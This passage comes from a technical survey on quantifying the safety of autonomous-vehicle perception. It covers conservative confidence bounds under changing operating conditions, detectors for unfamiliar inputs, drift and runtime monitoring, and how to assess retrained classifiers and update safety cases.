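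Popov also uses the example to argue that conservative Bayesian inference, which looks for the least favourable prior, isn't always conservative. Popov reports that it gives 93% confidence in an accident rate of at most 0.003, compared with 91% for the lumped model with a complete prior. The 93% must be wrong, because a worst case cannot be better than a case it covers. The calculation uses 82%, the prior probability of a rate up to 0.003, as the probability of a rate up to 0.001. Without this slip, the guaranteed confidence would stay at 82%. That is still higher than the multi-condition model's 76%, so Popov's objection holds in a weaker form. Salako and Muhammad reply in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the guarantee covers only priors combined with the same evidence and the same statistical model. An assessor who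 knows that conditions matter should include them before looking for the worst case.

### A separate estimate for each car

A customer's journeys are good evidence of their mix of driving conditions, but one car drives too little to measure accident rates. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) therefore combines the car's mix of conditions with accident rates from the whole fleet.

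In the 500-mile example, one car drove 7 of its 100 miles in condition 1 and another drove 45. If both start from the original mix of conditions and add their own miles, the fleet's updated rates give 0.00189 accidents per mile for the first car and 0.00257 for the second, which is 36% higher. A claim that the rate is below 0.002 would therefore be true only for the first car. The manufacturer could then warn or recall only the cars at higher risk, without waiting for a periodic safety review, which many industries hold once a year or less often.

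The method has not yet been applied to real data. Popov searched American, British and German accident databases and found none detailed enough.

### Bounds that allow for a different mix

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive a confidence bound without using a prior. They had nuclear protection systems in mind, but the bound applies to any system that has passed all nᵢ tests in each condition i. If qᵢ is the failure rate in condition i, the probability of passing them all is at most e^(−Σ nᵢqᵢ). At confidence 1 − α, we can therefore rule out every set of rates for which Σ nᵢqᵢ exceeds ln(1/α), which is about 3 for 95% confidence.

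The least favourable set that remains puts all the failures in the condition that is most common in use relative to its number of tests. If pᵢ is the share of condition i in use,

bound = max(pᵢ / nᵢ) · ln(1/α)

When the tests have the same mix of conditions as the operation, the formula reduces to the rule of three. At 95% confidence, it requires at least three tests in the condition that determines the maximum.

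Suppose the sign classifier makes no errors in 3,000 tests, 300 of them at night. For a fleet that meets 10% of its signs at night, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.001. If the night share rises to 40%, the bound becomes 3 × 0.4/300 = 0.004, although the classifier and its test record are the same. A tester who expects the mix to change could run 1,500 tests by day and 1,500 at night. The bound would then be 0.0018 for a 10% night share and 0.0012 for a 40% share, and it could not exceed 0.002 for any mix.

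For Popov's 500 miles and original shares of use, the bound is 0.0118 accidents per mile, but it would be 0.0060 if the miles had been divided according to those shares. Condition 4 determines the result because it makes up 30% of use but only 15% of the miles driven, while the most dangerous condition received more than enough driving.

Rare conditions can cause the largest errors. In an example by Bishop and Povyakalo, only 6 of 3,000 tests belong to the rarest of five classes. If that class grows from 0.2% of use to 10.2%, the bound rises from 0.001 to about 0.05 (0.04 by exact calculation). With 300 extra tests in that class, the bound rises to at most about 0.0023 for any shift of that size. With 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, it stays at 0.001 as long as no class grows by more than ten percentage points. An assessor who doesn't know how often each class occurs in use needs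 about 3,000 tests in every class.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Păsăreanu, 2025) describes a formal verification method that models a network's errors separately for each environment condition. A proof rule then bounds the whole system's error probability, however the conditions vary. The case studies are a system that guides aircraft on taxiways and a simulated small racing car.

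### Inputs of a kind never tested

Reweighting cannot help with inputs that nobody has tested. Without tests, their error rate could be as high as 1. If such inputs make up 1% of use, they could add up to 0.01 to pmi.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can reduce this risk. It can use a signal that also helps testers choose images, such as the distance from the training data. If the distance is too large, the vehicle ignores the label and slows down or asks the driver to take over. The probability that the vehicle acts on a wrong label is then

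(1 − u) · a + u · m · r

where u is the share of unfamiliar inputs, a the chance that a familiar input gets a wrong label and passes the detector, m the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses, and r the classifier's error rate on those it misses. If u is 1%, m is 10% and r is 50%, unfamiliar inputs contribute 0.0005. This is a tenth of what they would contribute without the detector if the classifier were wrong on half of them, but it still uses up half of a target of 0.001.

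The miss rate m is hard to measure because testers cannot in advance draw a random sample of the unfamiliar inputs that the vehicle will meet. If a detector recognised all 29 inputs in such a sample, the binomial formula would put m below 10% at 95% confidence. Testers have to use substitutes, such as foreign road signs, and the measured miss rate applies only to those substitutes.

The factors also depend on each other. An unknown sign that looks like a familiar one is likely to get past the detector and receive a confident wrong label, so r may be close to 1 for such signs. A stricter detector lowers m but causes more false alarms. If it rejects 5% of familiar images, it produces 1,800 false alarms an hour with a camera that takes ten images a second.

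### Monitoring without labels

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 academic publications and 36 other documents, such as blogs and white papers, and distinguishes several changes that can make a model less accurate after release. Data drift is a change in the inputs, as when a fleet drives more at night. Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers, as when a country gives an existing sign a new meaning. Label drift is a change in how common each correct answer is.

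The correct labels are often unavailable while a system is running, so monitors commonly use drift as a substitute for the error rate. But a monitor may raise an alarm over extra night driving when the assessor only needs to change the weights in the estimate. It may also miss stickers on a few signs, which can cause many errors but hardly affect the statistics of the images.

Measuring the error rate directly, by labelling a random sample of images from the road, reveals changes slowly. Suppose the pmi doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 and people label 3,000 images a month. The expected number of errors in each month's sample rises from three to six. An alarm that goes off at seven or more errors would give a false warning in about 3% of normal months, but it would detect the doubling in only 39% of the months after it happened.

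Other monitors check the vehicle's planned movement and intervene if it looks dangerous. Salako and Muhammad treat such a monitor as a classifier with two labels, "allow" and "intervene", and explain how to find the correct label. If the monitor allows a movement, the assessor can usually see what happened next. If it makes the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. The assessor has to simulate what would have happened without braking, and the answer depends on the simulation.

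Their invented log contains 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A fault tree requires the share of dangers that the monitor misses, which depends on how many of those decisions involved a danger. If only 20 did, the monitor missed 10% of the dangers, and the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 28%. As with the underwater robot's acoustic guidance, the relevant dangers are those that arise when the classifier is wrong, and a monitor that uses the same camera as the classifier may fail at the same time.

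A vehicle also has to notice when it leaves its operational design domain, because the safety claim does not apply outside it. Popov's method for individual cars does not cover failures to detect this. In the keynote talk *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Popov (2026) calls reliable detection "a serious technical problem".

### Does a proof still apply in a new environment?

A proof that a vehicle behaves safely depends on assumptions about its perception errors. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, developed a way to test whether those assumptions hold in a new environment:

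1. They divide the vehicle's possible situations into small states. For each state, they record how often the network makes an error of a given size, and put a Clopper–Pearson interval around each frequency.
2. A model-checking program finds the lowest probability of safe behaviour that any frequencies within these intervals allow.
3. They collect data in the new environment, compute a posterior distribution for the frequencies there, and measure how much of it lies within the old intervals.

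The result is a confidence level for a probability, such as 95% confidence that the vehicle has at least a 99% probability of behaving safely. The test uses recorded data before deployment, so it would not detect a change during a journey.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial example and on a simulated car that must climb a hill and estimates its position from images. The method reliably distinguished the original environment from altered ones. A new environment fits more easily into wider intervals, but these give a weaker safety guarantee.

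The weakest step is combining the confidences for individual states. Some states have little data, so Peper and colleagues use the median confidence over all states. That median could be 99% even if 40 of 100 states did not match, and those 40 might be the dangerous ones. They describe using the lowest confidence as more conservative, but even that can be too optimistic. If each of 100 states matches with 99% confidence and the states are independent, the chance that they all match is 37%.

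*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, proposes turning properties proved during design into checks that run while the system operates. It notes that these checks depend on how accurately the system translates physical conditions and the network's internal states into events they can test. For example, a rule against trusting the sign reader in fog works only if the car recognises fog.

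### A retrained classifier

Retraining can correct some errors and cause others. Suppose it lowers the sign classifier's error rate by day from 0.1% to 0.05% but raises the rate at night from 2% to 2.3%. The pmi then falls from 0.0029 to 0.00275 in a fleet that meets 10% of its signs at night, but rises from 0.0086 to 0.0095 in a fleet that meets 40% at night. Anyone who claims that the new version is an improvement therefore has to state the operational profile.

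Developers can compare two versions without labelling many images. They run both on the same random images from the operation, leaving out any that either version saw in training. When both versions give the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so only the disagreements affect the difference:

pmi of new version − pmi of old version = P(only the new one is wrong) − P(only the old one is wrong)

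Suppose the old and new versions disagree on 60 of 30,000 images. People label those 60 and find that the new version is right on 40, the old one on 15 and neither on 5. The pmi has fallen by about 25/30,000, or 0.0008. This is good evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't give the pmi itself, because the 60 images don't include any that both versions misclassify in the same way.

### What "no worse than before" is worth

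Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, expressed the claim of improvement as a probability c that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. If the old one is known to be p, the expected failure probability of the new system is at most

c · p + (1 − c)

The second term allows for the possibility that the new system is worse and fails every time. With p = 0.001 and c = 99%, the limit is 0.011, eleven times the old value. A few tests are enough to rule out a system that fails every time. By the same worst-case reasoning, 100 failure-free tests of the new system reduce the limit to about 0.00104.

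In practice the old system's failure probability is uncertain too. Littlewood and colleagues show that using its distribution as the prior for a new system, which may seem cautious, gives optimistic predictions after testing even if the new system is certain to be better. Suppose, as an invented example, that the old classifier has a 90% chance of a pmi of 0.0001 and a 10% chance of 0.01. An assessor who uses this prior for the new version and sees 1,000 failure-free tests will expect a pmi of 0.00010, because a classifier with a pmi of 0.01 would almost certainly have failed. But retraining may have improved the bad case from 0.01 to 0.001, which also makes it harder to detect. A classifier with a pmi of 0.001 passes 1,000 tests 37% of the time, so the expected pmi after the tests is 0.00014.

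Zhao and colleagues applied worst-case reasoning to a car that gets new software or moves to a new city. They start from a case in which, given strong prior confidence, 69 million miles without a death were enough to show that the old version is at least as safe as human drivers. If it is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no further driving. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is more than half the distance that Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026.

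Their formula also works for the sign classifier. Suppose that the old version has passed the 830 tests that support a pmi below 0.001, given 90% prior confidence in a pmi of at most 0.0001, and that no version can have a pmi below one in a million. The new version then needs this many failure-free tests for the same claim:

| Confidence φ that the new version is no worse | New failure-free tests needed |
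|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 240 |
| 95% | about 910 |
| 90% | about 1,450 |
| 80% | about 2,190 |

At 95%, the old evidence already saves no tests compared with a fresh assessment if 90% prior confidence in the new version is justified without it. If that confidence is not justified, the old evidence is still useful, because the classical formula requires 2,995 tests.

Small doubts also add up over a series of updates. If the developers are 99% confident that each of ten updates makes the software no worse, and the doubts are independent, they can be only about 90% confident that the tenth version is no worse than the original. If they had only the original tests to rely on, they would need about 1,450 new tests.

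Beyond a certain point, more testing of the old version increases the number of tests the new version needs. With φ at 99%, the new version needs no tests if the old one has passed 10,000, about 480 if the old one has passed 20,000, and about 3,780 if the old one has passed 50,000. As with doubts about independence, a very long run without failures can weaken the claim, here because it suggests that the old version is almost perfect and the new one could easily be worse. If φ is no higher than the 10% doubt that the old version meets its goal, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

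According to Salako and Muhammad, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have since extended these arguments, which use operation before a change as evidence of safety after it. Other work also relies on prior confidence that the software has no faults, which is hard to justify for a neural network.

### Keeping the safety case up to date

A change in one component's failure rate affects every calculation that uses that rate. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes how to update a safety case with new data. A Beta prior for how often each safeguard works comes from development tests and is updated with counts from operation. The assessor then enters the new value in the risk model for the whole system.

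In the invented fault tree for the underwater robot, misclassification may mislead the planner in 0.006 of approaches, and the acoustic guidance fails to correct it in 1% of those cases. Suppose that the 1% came from a Beta prior with parameters 2 and 198. In service, the guidance then fails in 4 of the next 100 cases where the camera is wrong. The parameters become 6 and 294, and the expected failure rate doubles to 2%. The probability of losing the safe distance is now

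0.00004 + 0.006 × 0.02 = 0.00016

which exceeds the limit of 0.0001. The classifier has not changed, but its allowance falls from 0.006 to 0.003. The operator has to improve one of the two components or restrict the robot's missions.

A manufacturer can also use an updated safety case to decide how fast to expand a fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) applies the gradual introduction used for new airliners to self-driving cars, with each safe period justifying a larger fleet in the next. A software update interrupts this process unless the manufacturer can justify a high φ. Releasing the new version to a few vehicles first also provides the new tests needed to support the claim.
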